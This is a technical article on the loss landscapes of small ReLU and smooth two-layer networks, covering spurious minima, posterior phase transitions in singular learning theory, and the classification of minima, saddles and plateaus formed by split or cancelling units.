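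The loss has other stationary points, at v₁w₁ = (c + 1)a and v₂w₂ = ca, for any c above 0 or below −1. At these points, the units' weight vectors point in the same direction and their outputs partly cancel. If c = 4, they compute 5 ReLU(a·x) − 4 ReLU(a·x) = ReLU(a·x). This network matches the target where a·x is positive and outputs zero where it is negative. Its loss is ‖a‖²/4, half that of a network that always outputs zero. The gradient vanishes because the units are active only where the residual is zero. Changing c within either range changes how much the units cancel but not the function they compute, so these points form continuous lines of equal loss.

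A symmetric infinite network can't get stuck this way, because each unit is paired with one pointing the opposite way. Tinaz and colleagues proved that, for two units, gradient descent still reaches the perfect fit with high probability if the starting weights are small and random, the output weights have opposite signs, and the number of training examples is at least a fixed multiple of the number of inputs.

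In simulations with 100 inputs, training a two-unit network failed only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. Larger networks usually succeeded because their output weights rarely all start with the same sign. With four units, the individual input weights did not line up with a, but the positive units' combined weights equalled a and the negative units' equalled −a. This solution works because two pairs of units whose slopes add up to a can fit the line as well as one pair can.

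### Symmetry without zero sums

Some symmetric targets do not allow exact reversal. Reordering the input coordinates does not change the target ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x_d), because it only permutes the slopes, which are the coordinate vectors. But the slopes sum to (1, …, 1), which reordering also leaves unchanged, so the earlier argument from rotations does not apply. No subset of the slopes sums to zero either, since none has a negative entry.

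Safran and Shamir showed that the loss for this target has many spurious minima, meaning local minima that are not global. Arjevani and Field studied the structure of these minima for standard normal inputs and output weights fixed at 1. They put the network's input weights in a matrix with one row per unit. When the network has as many units as the target, one perfect fit is the identity matrix, which doesn't change when any same reordering is applied to both its rows and its columns.

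The spurious minima that stochastic gradient descent found keep much of this symmetry. In one example with six units, the matrix is unchanged by all 120 reorderings that keep the last position fixed, compared with 720 for the identity matrix, so its 36 entries take at most five different values. Arjevani and Field call this pattern the principle of least symmetry breaking, but the evidence for it is largely experimental. When they doubled half of the target's weights, which reduced its symmetry, the new critical points had the predicted structure. The pattern also appeared for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, but not for inputs between 0 and 2.

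With so few distinct weights, one can calculate the minima almost explicitly. Arjevani and Field (2020) expressed families of them as power series in one over the square root of the number of units. Their *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) did the same with trainable output weights, again with as many units as inputs. For nine or more inputs, their families include the following, where "reversed" means pointing roughly opposite to the corresponding target unit.

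| Units reversed | Approximate loss for large d | Number of such minima, apart from rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| None (global minimum) | 0 | d! |
| One | 0.297/d | d · d! |
| Two | 0.595/d | d! · d(d − 1)/2 |
| Three | 0.892/d | d! · d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 |
| All | 0.182 − 0.424/√d | d! |

Most of these minima fit well. With 100 inputs, the loss is about 0.003 with one unit reversed and 0.14 with all of them reversed, compared with about 17 for the best constant output. In experiments, a standard random initialisation tended to lead to the families whose loss shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

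The spurious minima have nearly the same curvature as the global ones. Arjevani and Field proved that, when the output weights are set to one, the Hessian eigenvalues of all these families agree up to terms of order 1/√d. They also treated d as a continuous number and found that the family with one reversed unit changes from saddles to minima as d increases past about 5.71. Adding units can turn such minima back into saddles.

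These minima need not involve cancelling units, although the one-unit family resembles an orientation reversal. The network has a unit close to ReLU(−x_d) in place of ReLU(x_d), so it is missing the linear term x_d. Each of the other units has a small extra weight of about 2/d on x_d. About half of them are active on a typical input, so together they add roughly (d/2)(2/d)x_d = x_d. The number of active units varies across inputs, which would leave a loss of about 0.5/d, but small adjustments to the other weights reduce this to 0.297/d. When x_d is negative, the reversed unit's slope along x_d roughly offsets the others' extra slopes, but the active units' full input gradients do not sum to zero.

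## Which arrangement does the posterior prefer in toy regression?

Two arrangements of units that fit a target equally well have the same loss, but Bayesian statistics can still rank them by the posterior probability around each. Carroll's thesis makes this comparison for small ReLU networks. For a triangular target that both arrangements fit perfectly, there was less probability around the cancelling arrangement than around the outward-facing one.

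### Posterior mass and free energy

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's parameters before any data arrive. The data turn it into the posterior, which gives more weight to parameters that predict the labels well. Suppose each label is the target's value plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and let u stand for all the weights and biases together. After n training examples, the posterior density is proportional to

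φ(u) e^(−nL_n(u)),

where φ is the prior density and L_n(u) is half the mean squared error on those examples. Small differences in loss have large effects. With 1,000 examples and equal prior density, lowering the loss by 0.01 multiplies the posterior density by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

A narrow region of high density can still hold less probability than a wide region of lower density. A phase is a region of parameter space around one kind of solution, and its posterior mass is the integral of the density over that region. Its free energy is

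F_n = −log ∫ φ(u) e^(−nL_n(u)) du,

with the integral taken over the phase. A lower free energy means a larger share of the posterior, and a difference of 1 means that the shares differ by a factor of e.

For large n, the free energy of a phase is approximately

nL_n(u*) + λ log n,

where u* is the best setting in the phase and λ is the learning coefficient. The volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε falls. For the loss u², this volume is an interval with width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For u⁴, λ is 1/4. In simple cases, each direction with ordinary curvature adds 1/2 and each exactly flat direction adds nothing. The valley wq = 1 of the one-unit network therefore has λ = 1/2, although the network has two parameters. The term λ log n appears because most of a phase's mass lies where the loss is within a small multiple of 1/n of the minimum,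 and the volume of that region is proportional to n^(−λ).

Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, defines the learning coefficient algebraically. A change of coordinates turns the excess loss into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂)⋯, and the volume element into a similar product with exponents h₁, h₂, and so on. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and the multiplicity m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For example, if the target is zero, the network q·ReLU(wx) has a loss proportional to w²q². Both coordinates give 1/2, so m = 2, and the volume near w = q = 0 where the loss is below ε shrinks like √ε log(1/ε) instead of √ε. According to *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), the multiplicity lowers the free energy by (m − 1) log log n, and the remaining correction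 stays bounded as n grows.

Aoyagi also proves that the learning coefficient and its multiplicity do not depend on the prior, provided the prior density is positive at the solution. The prior affects only the bounded remainder. If two phases have the same loss, learning coefficient and multiplicity, they differ only in this remainder, so the ratio of their masses depends on the prior and on the exact widths of the two valleys, even with unlimited data.

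The learning coefficient λ also affects prediction. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, recall that the average Bayesian generalisation error is the increase in average free energy from adding one example, minus a constant for the noise. With n examples, this error is about λ/n when the network can represent the target and the loss is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point.

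A phase transition is a sharp change in the posterior as the target, the amount of data or some other setting varies. In a first-order transition, a different phase becomes the one with the lowest free energy. Carroll illustrates this with a loss that has one parameter and two minima, a sharp one with zero loss and a broader one with slightly higher loss. The broader minimum has the lower free energy until there are about 17 examples, after which its extra loss outweighs the benefit of its width.

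In the second-order transitions he describes, phases merge or one of them disappears. For example, the loss (u + 1 − t)²(u − 1 + t)⁴ has two minima when t is below 1, with learning coefficients 1/2 and 1/4. At t = 1 they merge into the single minimum of u⁶, whose learning coefficient is 1/6. Physicists define the order of a transition by which derivative of the free energy is discontinuous. With finite data the free energy usually changes smoothly, so an experiment shows a rapid change instead of a discontinuity.

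### When one unit is almost enough

Carroll ran two experiments, both with inputs uniform on the square [−1, 1]² and a standard normal prior on every parameter. He sampled the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a ball rolling over a surface whose height is minus the log of the posterior density. The ball gets random pushes, and the sampler records its position at intervals. In a long enough run, the fraction of samples in a region approaches that region's posterior mass. Carroll averaged four trials of 20,000 samples for each target. He multiplied each unit's input weights by |q_i| before plotting them so that rescaled copies of a unit would appear at the same point.

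The first target was

ReLU(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ − 1/3) + ReLU(−x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ − 1/3),

and the network had two units. At θ = 0, the target's units face in opposite directions. As θ increases, they rotate towards each other, and at θ = π/2 they coincide, so a single unit can compute the target 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1/3). Carroll compared a two-unit phase, in which both rescaled weight vectors have length about 1, with a one-unit phase, in which one has length about 2 and the other about 0.

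The one-unit phase overtook the two-unit phase at θ ≈ 1.26, about 18 degrees before one unit becomes sufficient. Carroll interprets this as a first-order transition, in which the one-unit phase's lower complexity outweighs its higher loss. At intermediate angles, a growing share of samples fell into neither phase. He attributes this to his fixed phase boundaries, which do not follow the solutions perfectly.

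A calculation separate from Carroll's shows how small the extra loss is. The one-unit network 2 ReLU(x₂ sin θ − 1/3) differs from the target only where exactly one of the target's units is active. For θ above about 1.03, where this region stays clear of the top edge of the square, the mean squared error is

cos³θ / (12 sin θ).

At θ = 1.26 this is 0.0025, and adjusting the weights can only lower it. For comparison, the best constant output has a mean squared error of about 0.15 at θ = π/2.

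The saving in complexity comes partly from the bounded inputs, because a unit is off on the whole square whenever b is less than −(|w₁| + |w₂|). About 11% of units drawn from the prior meet this condition, and all four of their parameters are free. The working unit and the output bias have five parameters, one of which is free because the unit can be rescaled. The other four directions have ordinary curvature, so λ = 2. A fit that needs both units has nine parameters and two free rescalings, so λ = 7/2.

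On this count, the one-unit phase lowers the free energy by about 1.5 log n, but its extra loss raises it by n cos³θ/(24 sin θ). The two terms are equal at θ ≈ 1.25 with 10,000 examples and at θ ≈ 1.41 with 100,000. These estimates omit the constant terms, so they show the direction of the change better than the exact angle. As n grows, the loss term grows faster than the log term, so the transition moves towards π/2. The angle 1.26 is therefore specific to Carroll's setup, including its sample size.

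Carroll explained the result with a theorem for ReLU networks. Nagayasu and Watanabe proved that the average free energy is at most

nS + λ_ReLU log n + C,

where S is the entropy of the noise and C does not depend on n. For bounded inputs, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the target network, however many surplus units the trained network has. With two inputs and m target units, there are 4m + 1 parameters. The value is therefore 9/2 when the target needs both units and 5/2 when it needs one. Their construction also gives surplus units negative biases that keep them off.

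The theorem agrees with Carroll's result but does not fully explain it. It gives an upper bound on the free energy of the whole posterior, while ranking two phases requires the free energy of each. The bound also does not account for the free rescalings, which is why it exceeds the values 7/2 and 2 above. Nagayasu and Watanabe needed a separate proof because the standard theory requires analyticity and the ReLU is not analytic. The volume of low-loss parameters is still well defined for a ReLU network, but the usual free-energy formula does not follow automatically.

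### Why one dead unit beats two half-units

At θ = π/2, the network can fit the target perfectly by combining two units, whose rescaled weight vectors must point in the same direction and have lengths that add up to 2. Carroll expected the one-unit phase to dominate here, and it did, but he was surprised by how little posterior mass lay near the equal split, where each vector has length 1.

The shape of the loss around the split explains this. When both units contribute, the fit constrains four combinations of parameters: the two coordinates of the total slope, the total of the terms q_i b_i, and the output bias. The loss grows with the square of an error in any of these. Two other directions separate the units' fold lines while keeping the totals fixed. If the lines move apart by δ, the output has an error of order δ in a strip whose width is also of order δ, so the mean squared error grows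 like δ³. The remaining three directions are flat. Two of them rescale the units, and the third shifts weight between them.

Each of the four quadratic directions adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, and each of the two cubic directions adds 1/3, for a total of 8/3. The coefficient is 2 when the spare unit is off everywhere, because an off unit can vary in every direction, while a half-unit has to stay nearly aligned with its partner. The one-unit phase's advantage therefore grows like n^(2/3), a factor of 100 at n = 1,000, before any constant factors.

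Carroll also considered the prior, since a normal distribution centred on zero might favour a dead unit. The preference remained under a flatter prior, but the chains became unstable and produced samples with very high loss, so this check is weak. A result in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt that the prior caused the preference. If a unit splits into two copies that carry shares c and 1 − c of its contribution, a squared weight penalty is smallest when all the unit's weights are multiplied by √c in one copy and √(1 − c) in the other. The total penalty is then the same for every c. Since a normal prior is equivalent to such a penalty, its highest density is also the same for every split. Rügamer works with networks without biases, but the calculation is the same if the bias counts as one more input weight.

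Rügamer instead describes the posterior over these splits as the limit of a tube of uniform width around the set of perfect fits, which gives equal and lopsided splits the same thickness. In Carroll's network, the low-loss region is thicker where one unit carries little weight, because the fold lines can separate further there. If a unit's share is c, moving its fold line by δ gives an error proportional to c²δ³ when c is small. A uniform tube works for describing which weights give the same function, but it leaves out the differences in thickness that favour the one-unit phase here.

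### Deforming the triangle

Carroll's second experiment tested orientation reversal. The target had three units, each with output weight 1 and bias −1/3, and the slopes

(1/2, √3/2), (−ϑ, 0) and (1/2, −√3/2).

At ϑ = 1 the target is the triangle from Carroll's family of polygon targets, so reversing all three units, which makes them all active inside the triangle, gives an equally good fit. The triangle covers about 14% of the square. Carroll then increased ϑ from 1 to 3, which lengthened one slope so that the three slopes no longer balanced. He identified each arrangement from a plot of the input weights.

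Carroll originally called the two phases "weight annihilation" and "non-weight annihilation". A reader pointed out that the slopes add up to zero in both arrangements when ϑ = 1, so the names did not distinguish them. Carroll agreed that "weight cancellation" and "non-weight cancellation" were better, since only the reversed arrangement has a region where active units cancel. He also confirmed that the cancelling phase is the one the posterior never prefers, and that a sentence in his online account had mistakenly named the other phase.

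Even at ϑ = 1, where both arrangements fit exactly, the cancelling phase held less posterior mass than the other. Its share fell as ϑ increased, and the phase disappeared from the samples near ϑ = 2. Carroll calls this a second-order transition because the phase is destroyed instead of exchanging places with another.

The formula for orientation reversal gives the error caused by the deformation. Reversing the three units and setting the output bias to −1 leaves out the term (1 − ϑ)x₁. Since x₁² averages 1/3 on the square, the mean squared error is (ϑ − 1)²/3, which is 0.0033 at ϑ = 1.1 and 0.33 at ϑ = 2. These values are upper limits because the network can reduce the error by readjusting its weights.

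Before the weights readjust, the extra loss multiplies the phase's mass by e^(−n(ϑ − 1)²/6). With 100 examples, this factor is about 0.016 at ϑ = 1.5 and 0.00000006 at ϑ = 2. With 1,000 examples, it is 0.0013 at ϑ = 1.2. The value of ϑ at which the phase disappears therefore depends on the amount of data, how well the weights readjust, and how many samples the experimenter draws, so ϑ = 2 is not special. Four trials of 20,000 samples each are unlikely to reveal a phase that holds less than about 1/80,000 of the posterior.

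In reply to another question, Carroll wrote that such alternative arrangements are always local minima of the loss, even when they are no longer global minima. By this account, the reversed arrangement remains a local minimum when ϑ is above 1, as the one-unit arrangement in the first experiment does when θ is below π/2. The one-unit phase can have a larger share of the posterior than the perfect fit because its extra loss is small and it occupies more volume. The reversed arrangement has no comparable volume advantage, so its share starts smaller and shrinks further as the target changes.

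The sampler adds some uncertainty to the second experiment. A three-unit network has no path of perfect fits between the two arrangements, so a chain must pass through parameters with higher loss to move between them. If chains rarely do so, the measured shares partly reflect where each chain first settled, and four trials per target offer limited protection against this. The first experiment is less vulnerable to this problem at θ = π/2, where a continuous set of perfect fits connects the equal split to the one-unit solution.

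### Is cancellation itself the reason?

The number of parameters cannot explain the preference at ϑ = 1, because both arrangements have three units and 13 parameters. Carroll instead points to the inner region where the units cancel. In a simpler example, he calculated that the relative error in this region strongly affects which phase the posterior favours, and that extending the range of inputs reduces the effect. He suggests that the two phases may have the same learning coefficient but differ in finer details of their geometry, and he calls this speculative.

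For the average loss over all inputs, a direct count supports him. Three of the 13 parameter directions are free rescalings. If the other ten all have ordinary curvature, λ = 5 in both arrangements. The curvature condition fails only if some combination of small changes in those ten directions leaves the output unchanged to first order. Such a combination could not create a jump in the output across any fold line, so each unit could contribute only a multiple of its own ReLU output. But the three ReLU outputs bend along different lines, so they cannot cancel one another or add up to a constant, and no such combination exists. This holds whichever way the units face, so any lasting preference at ϑ = 1 must come from the constant factor, not from a different power of n.

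We can calculate such a factor for the earlier one-input example. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [−a, a], with a > 1, and the target is ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2. The cancelling arrangement is ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 − x). We first let only the two input weights vary, with a flat prior.

Near each solution, the loss is approximately quadratic, so the posterior is approximately Gaussian. Its volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant of the Hessian. In the outward-facing arrangement, the two units are never active together, so the Hessian has two equal eigenvalues, (a³ − 1)/(6a). In the cancelling arrangement, both units are active between −1 and 1, and the eigenvalues are (a³ − 1)/(6a) and (a³ + 3)/(6a). The outward-facing arrangement therefore has

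√((a³ + 3)/(a³ − 1))

times the volume.

The larger eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which both input weights increase by the same amount δ. In the cancelling arrangement, this adds 2δx to the output between −1 and 1. In the outward-facing arrangement, both units are off in this inner region, so the same change has no effect there. If the weights change by opposite amounts, the errors in the inner region cancel and neither arrangement has an advantage. This agrees with Carroll's explanation that active units can introduce errors in a region where inactive units cannot.

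The difference is much larger if all the parameters can vary. Each unit then has a slope, an offset and one free rescaling, and the output bias is a fifth constrained quantity. The same Gaussian calculation gives a volume ratio of

√(1 + 16/(a − 1)³).

| Inputs between −a and a | Volume ratio, input weights only | Volume ratio, all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | 1.64 | 11.4 |
| a = 2 | 1.25 | 4.12 |
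| a = 3 | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| a = 5 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| a = 10 | 1.002 | 1.01 |

Both ratios are above 1, so the outward-facing arrangement always has more volume. Both tend to 1 as the input range grows. When a is close to 1, few inputs lie beyond the folds, and the error in the middle matters most. The ratios do not depend on the number of examples, so more data would not remove the preference. They apply to this target, and the ratio for the triangle may be different.

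Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) warn in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* against using Hessian determinants for neural networks, because a zero eigenvalue makes the Gaussian volume infinite. The first calculation avoids this problem by fixing the output weights. The second separates out the free rescalings, which contribute equally to both arrangements because the weights in the two arrangements have the same absolute values. The method would fail with a surplus unit, as the cubic directions in Carroll's first experiment show.

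The output bias is a confound in the triangular experiment. The outward-facing arrangement has output bias 0, while the cancelling one needs −1. All the other parameters can keep the same absolute values, so only the output bias changes the prior density. Under a standard normal prior, the density at −1 is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, times the density at 0. If the two valleys had the same shape, this difference alone would leave the cancelling arrangement with 38% of their combined posterior mass.

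In the one-input example, the prior has the opposite effect. The output bias is 2 in the outward-facing arrangement and 0 in the cancelling one, so the prior favours the cancelling arrangement by a factor of e² (about 7.4). At a = 2, this more than offsets the volume ratio of 4.12, and with plenty of data the cancelling arrangement would hold about 1.8 times as much posterior mass as the outward-facing one. A Bayesian sampler can therefore favour cancellation if the target contains a suitable constant.

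Carroll's result combines at least two effects, which his experiment does not separate. Adding 1/2 to the triangular target would make the output biases 1/2 and −1/2, which have equal prior density. Any remaining preference at ϑ = 1 would come from the shapes of the valleys, assuming the chains moved freely between them.

### What later calculations add

Carroll published a shorter account of the experiments in an online series in June 2023. The series introduction, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, describes the core theorems as rigorously proven but their implications for modern deep learning as speculative. The experiments used networks with two or three units. Carroll inferred the phases from the concentration of samples and did not estimate their free energies or learning coefficients, because he considered them too difficult to estimate by sampling.

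Mathematicians have since found more ways to calculate the missing coefficients, at least for smooth models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for the exact coefficient at the origin of any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The algorithm also works on two-parameter slices of a larger model, which would provide known values for checking a sampler. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks with one hidden layer (three layers, counting the input and output). In a worked example, it restricts the calculation to part of a solution's neighbourhood where the algebra is easier. Leaving out some low-loss parameters can only reduce the volume, so the result is an upper bound on the coefficient.

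In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derive exact formulas for networks with quadratic activations and use them to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and then, after much longer training, abruptly begins to generalise. They interpret grokking as a transition between two regions of nearly zero loss with different learning coefficients. Carroll's one-unit transition also involves different coefficients, so more data can strengthen the preference at θ = π/2. His two triangular arrangements have equal coefficients at ϑ = 1, so a sampler that measured only λ could not distinguish them.

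## When is a cancelling arrangement a minimum, a plateau or a saddle?

An arrangement that fits the training data perfectly has zero residual on every training input, so it is a global minimum whether or not its units cancel. While the network still makes errors, whether cancelling units can stall its training depends on how the residual relates to each unit.

To shorten the formulas, let x include a constant coordinate equal to 1, so that the bias becomes one of the input weights. For squared error, define

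h(w) = E[r(x) σ(w·x)],

where the residual r stays fixed as w varies. A unit with output weight q and input weights w then has derivative h(w) for its output weight and q∇h(w) for its input weights.

### Inserting a pair that cancels

Adding a zero-type pair, with shared input weights w and output weights q and −q, to a network that makes errors does not change the function or the residual. The pair is stationary only if h(w) and ∇h(w) are both zero, meaning the residual is orthogonal to each unit's output and to that output's derivatives. With d inputs, these are d + 2 equations in the d + 1 components of w, so they usually have no solution. But if the network is already at a stationary point, the input weights of any unit with non-zero output weight satisfy all of them, so a pair that copies those weights does too.

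An example small enough to check by hand uses the activation function σ(z) = z + z² + z³, which is smooth and always increasing. The network has no biases, the training inputs are −1 and 1, and the targets are 2 and 4. With one unit, the lowest possible loss is 2.5, at output weight 1 and input weight 1. The outputs there are −1 and 3, so the residuals are −3 and −1, which gives

h(w) = w(w − 1)².

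Both h and its slope are zero at w = 1, where the pair copies the existing unit. At w = 2, h is 2 and its slope is 5, so gradient descent lowers both output weights and moves the two input weights in opposite directions. At w = 0, h is zero but its slope is 1, so the input weights still move apart.

Even the pair at w = 1 is a saddle. Moving both units to w = 1.1 leaves the loss at 2.5 because they still cancel, but h(1.1) is 0.011, so a small reduction in both output weights now lowers the loss. The same argument works with a shift as small as we like, so there are points of lower loss arbitrarily close to the original pair.

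This argument works for any zero-type pair unless h is zero throughout a neighbourhood of w. In a ReLU network, this can happen if the pair is inactive on every training input. It can also happen if the pair is active on every training input and the residual averages zero and is uncorrelated with each input coordinate. The pair can then add only a linear function, which does not reduce the error to first order.

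Reversing the orientation of a set of ReLU units whose slopes sum to zero preserves the loss but can change the gradient. Suppose the network is at a stationary point before the reversal. Because the network has an output bias, the residual r then satisfies E[r] = 0. A reversed unit is on where it used to be off, so the derivative for its input weights changes from zero to q E[r x]. The reversed arrangement is therefore stationary only if the residual is uncorrelated with every input coordinate.

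Symmetry can guarantee that the residual is uncorrelated with both inputs. If a rotation of the plane by less than a full turn preserves the target, the network's function and the input distribution, it also leaves the vector of correlations between the residual and the two inputs unchanged, so that vector must be zero. Without such a guarantee, reversing an imperfect network usually gives a network that has the same loss but that gradient descent can still improve.

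### Splitting one unit into two

Duplicate units can form minima that are not global. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) took a smaller network at a stationary point and split one of its units in two. If the original unit has input weights w and output weight a, both copies keep the input weights w, and their output weights are (1 − γ)a and γa.

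Together, the copies compute what the original unit did, so the residual stays the same. The derivative for each output weight is h(w), which was already zero. The derivatives for the input weights are (1 − γ)a∇h(w) and γa∇h(w), which are also zero. The larger network is therefore stationary for every real γ, and these points form a line of equal loss.

The copies share the output weight equally at γ = 1/2. At γ = 0 or γ = 1, one copy has output weight zero. When γ is below 0 or above 1, the output weights have opposite signs, so the copies partly cancel. For example, the output weights are −a and 2a at γ = 2.

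To find out which of these points are minima, Fukumizu and Amari examined the second-order behaviour of the loss. A short derivation lets the copies' input weights separate by a small vector u while their weighted average stays at w:

w₁ = w − γu and w₂ = w + (1 − γ)u.

The first-order changes in the two copies' outputs cancel. The second-order change in the network's output is

½ a γ(1 − γ) σ''(w·x)(u·x)².

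Let ℓ' be the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the network's output, which for squared error is the residual. Multiplying by ℓ' and averaging over the inputs gives the change in the loss:

½ γ(1 − γ) uᵀBu, with B = a E[ℓ' σ''(w·x) x xᵀ].

The loss also depends on the square of the output change, but that term is fourth order in u. For squared error, B is the Hessian of h multiplied by a, so B measures how h curves where it touches zero.

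The copies can also change together. Changing their average input weights or total output weight has the same effect as making that change to the original unit. If the smaller network was at a local minimum, small changes of this kind cannot lower the loss, so whether the new point is a minimum, a plateau or a saddle depends on the signs of γ(1 − γ) and of B's eigenvalues.

| Matrix B | Copies with the same sign (0 < γ < 1) | Copies with opposite signs (γ < 0 or γ > 1) |
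|---|---|---|
| Positive definite (all eigenvalues positive) | Local minima | Saddles |
| Negative definite (all eigenvalues negative) | Saddles | Local minima |
| Indefinite (eigenvalues of both signs) | Saddles | Saddles |

Fukumizu and Amari's theorem also requires the Hessian of the smaller network to be positive definite, so the smaller network cannot have flat directions of its own. They proved the result for tanh units and showed that it extends to other common smooth activation functions, such as the logistic sigmoid. It does not depend on a particular loss function or on any special property of the target.

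They described their result as the first formal proof that local minima exist in such networks. Researchers had long disagreed about whether the XOR task had any, until others proved that a small network trained on it had none at finite weights.

In the example above, the second derivative of h at w = 1 is B = 2, so the points with γ between 0 and 1 are local minima. For instance, with equal output weights and input weights 1 + s and 1 − s, the loss is exactly 2.5 + s² + 5s⁴. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a loss of 2.5, even though two units can reach zero loss with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1.75 and 1.25.

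With different data, the partly cancelling copies can form a local minimum instead. Suppose the inputs are −1, 1 and 2, and the targets are −1.9, 2.7 and 14. The one-unit network with both weights equal to 1 is again a local minimum, with residuals 0.9, 0.3 and 0 and a loss of 0.15. Here h(w) = −0.2w(w − 1)² and B = −0.4. Two copies with output weights −1 and 2 therefore form a local minimum, while two copies that each have output weight 1/2 form a saddle. Both have the same loss, and the loss falls in some direction from the saddle, so the partly cancelling minimum is not global.

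### The ends of the interval and the ReLU

At γ = 0 and γ = 1, one copy has output weight zero, and Fukumizu and Amari's theorem classifies both points as saddles when B is definite. The Hessian alone does not show this, because it has no negative eigenvalues at these points. Martinelli and colleagues note that d additional eigenvalues vanish there, one for each input weight of the copy with zero output weight.

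The loss can also fall very slowly near these points. In the first example, moving the silent copy's input weight from 1 to 1.1 does not by itself change the loss. If the other weights stay fixed, choosing the best output weight for that copy then lowers the loss of 2.5 by only about 0.000008.

Fukumizu and Amari found another set of stationary points by adding a unit whose output weight and input weights are zero and whose bias can take any value. They proved that these points are always saddles.

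For a ReLU unit, σ'' is zero except at the fold, so if the inputs have a smooth distribution, B depends only on the residual along the fold line. Suppose a unit with positive output weight is split into two copies that also have positive output weights. Separating the copies replaces one sharp bend with two gentler ones, which raises the function near the fold. This increases the loss if the network was above the target there and decreases it if the network was below. If the copies' output weights have opposite signs, separating them lowers the function near the fold, so the effect on the loss is reversed.

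Fukumizu and Amari's theorem does not apply directly to ReLU neurons. Scaling one copy's input weights up and the other's down, in the right proportion, leaves the function unchanged, so B always has a zero eigenvalue. If no input in a finite training set lies exactly on the fold, small enough weight changes do not move the fold past any input, so B is entirely zero.

### More than two copies

*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) extends the classification to any number of copies. Each copy receives a share of the original output weight, and the shares add up to 1 but can be negative. With k copies, this produces a plateau of k − 1 dimensions, where a plateau is a connected set of stationary points with equal loss.

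Their results cover two-layer networks with one output, squared error and a twice continuously differentiable activation function. They also proved that the loss of such a network has no local maxima except where it is locally constant, so every other stationary point is a minimum or a saddle. The classification separates plateaus made up only of minima, those made up only of saddles, and those that contain both.

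| Starting point in the smaller network | Points on the plateau | Kind of plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Local minimum, B positive definite | Minima where every share is positive, saddles elsewhere | Mixed |
| Local minimum, B negative definite | Minima where one share is positive and all the others are negative, saddles elsewhere | Mixed |
| Local minimum, B indefinite | Saddles | All-saddle |
| Local minimum, B non-zero with some zero eigenvalues and the rest of one sign | Saddles wherever the shares match neither pattern above | Not all-minimum |
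| Local minimum, B zero, but h non-zero at points arbitrarily close to w | At least one saddle | Not all-minimum |
| Local minimum, unit's outputs on the training data constant for all nearby input weights | Minima | All-minimum |
| Saddle | Saddles | All-saddle |

The rows that start from a local minimum assume the minimum has nonzero loss. Ding and colleagues do not need the smaller network's Hessian to be positive definite. In their proof, they compare each nearby setting of the larger network with a smaller network in which one unit has the copies' total output weight and the weighted average of their input weights. If B has the right sign, separating the copies can only add to the smaller network's loss, which is already at a local minimum.

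The rule for negative definite B follows from the two-copy case. If two copies have positive shares, separating them while keeping their weighted average fixed lowers the loss. So a minimum can have only one positive share, and that share must exceed 1 to make up for the negative ones. For example, shares of 3, −1 and −1 give a minimum, while shares of 1.5, 0.5 and −1 give a saddle.

The same classification covers an exact zero-type pair that copies an existing unit. If the original unit keeps its full output weight and the new pair has shares s and −s, the three shares are 1, s and −s, which match neither pattern that allows a minimum. The point is therefore a saddle whenever B is non-zero. The earlier argument, in which both units of the pair move together, gives the same result. Copies that only partly cancel can therefore be stable in cases where an exactly cancelling pair is unstable.

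If a plateau starts at a saddle of the smaller network, every point on it is a saddle, because the larger network can reproduce any change that lowers the smaller network's loss. Moving all the copies of a unit together has the same effect as changing the original unit.

All-minimum plateaus are exceptional. Ding and colleagues prove that one arises if the unit's output on every training input stays exactly the same under small changes to its input weights. A tanh or softplus unit meets this condition only if all the training inputs are zero and it has no bias. The classification leaves a small gap for units whose outputs vary under such changes but stay orthogonal to the residual, and these can also give all-minimum plateaus. For example, a tanh network without biases, trained on inputs −1 and 1 with both targets equal to 1, always gives opposite outputs on the two inputs. At any width,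 its loss is therefore lowest when both outputs are zero, so splitting a unit of a network that outputs zero produces only global minima. For ReLU-like networks, Ding and colleagues cite a separate classification by Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024).

### Minima that training can leave without climbing

Unlike the bottom of a bowl, a local minimum on a splitting line can have a path to a lower loss that never goes uphill. In the first example, we can increase γ from 1/2 to 2 without changing the loss, and then lower the loss by separating the copies.

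In *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021) studied such cases using a definition from earlier work on XOR. A connected region of local minima with equal loss is non-attracting if there are points arbitrarily close to it from which a path of non-increasing loss leads to a loss lower than the region's. Their example is the function x²(1 − y²). Every point with x = 0 and y between −1 and 1 is a local minimum with value zero. Moving along the line x = 0 past y = 1 keeps the value at zero, and any sideways step from there makes it negative.

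These regions can occur in networks of any width. Petzka and Sminchisescu trained a single-unit network to a local minimum with non-zero loss, using data from a network with two sigmoid units. They then split the unit repeatedly with γ between 0 and 1, which preserves the sign of B at each step. The resulting wider networks also have local minima with non-zero loss, even when they have more units than training examples. This contradicted a conjecture by Nguyen and Hein that all local minima in such wide networks are global.

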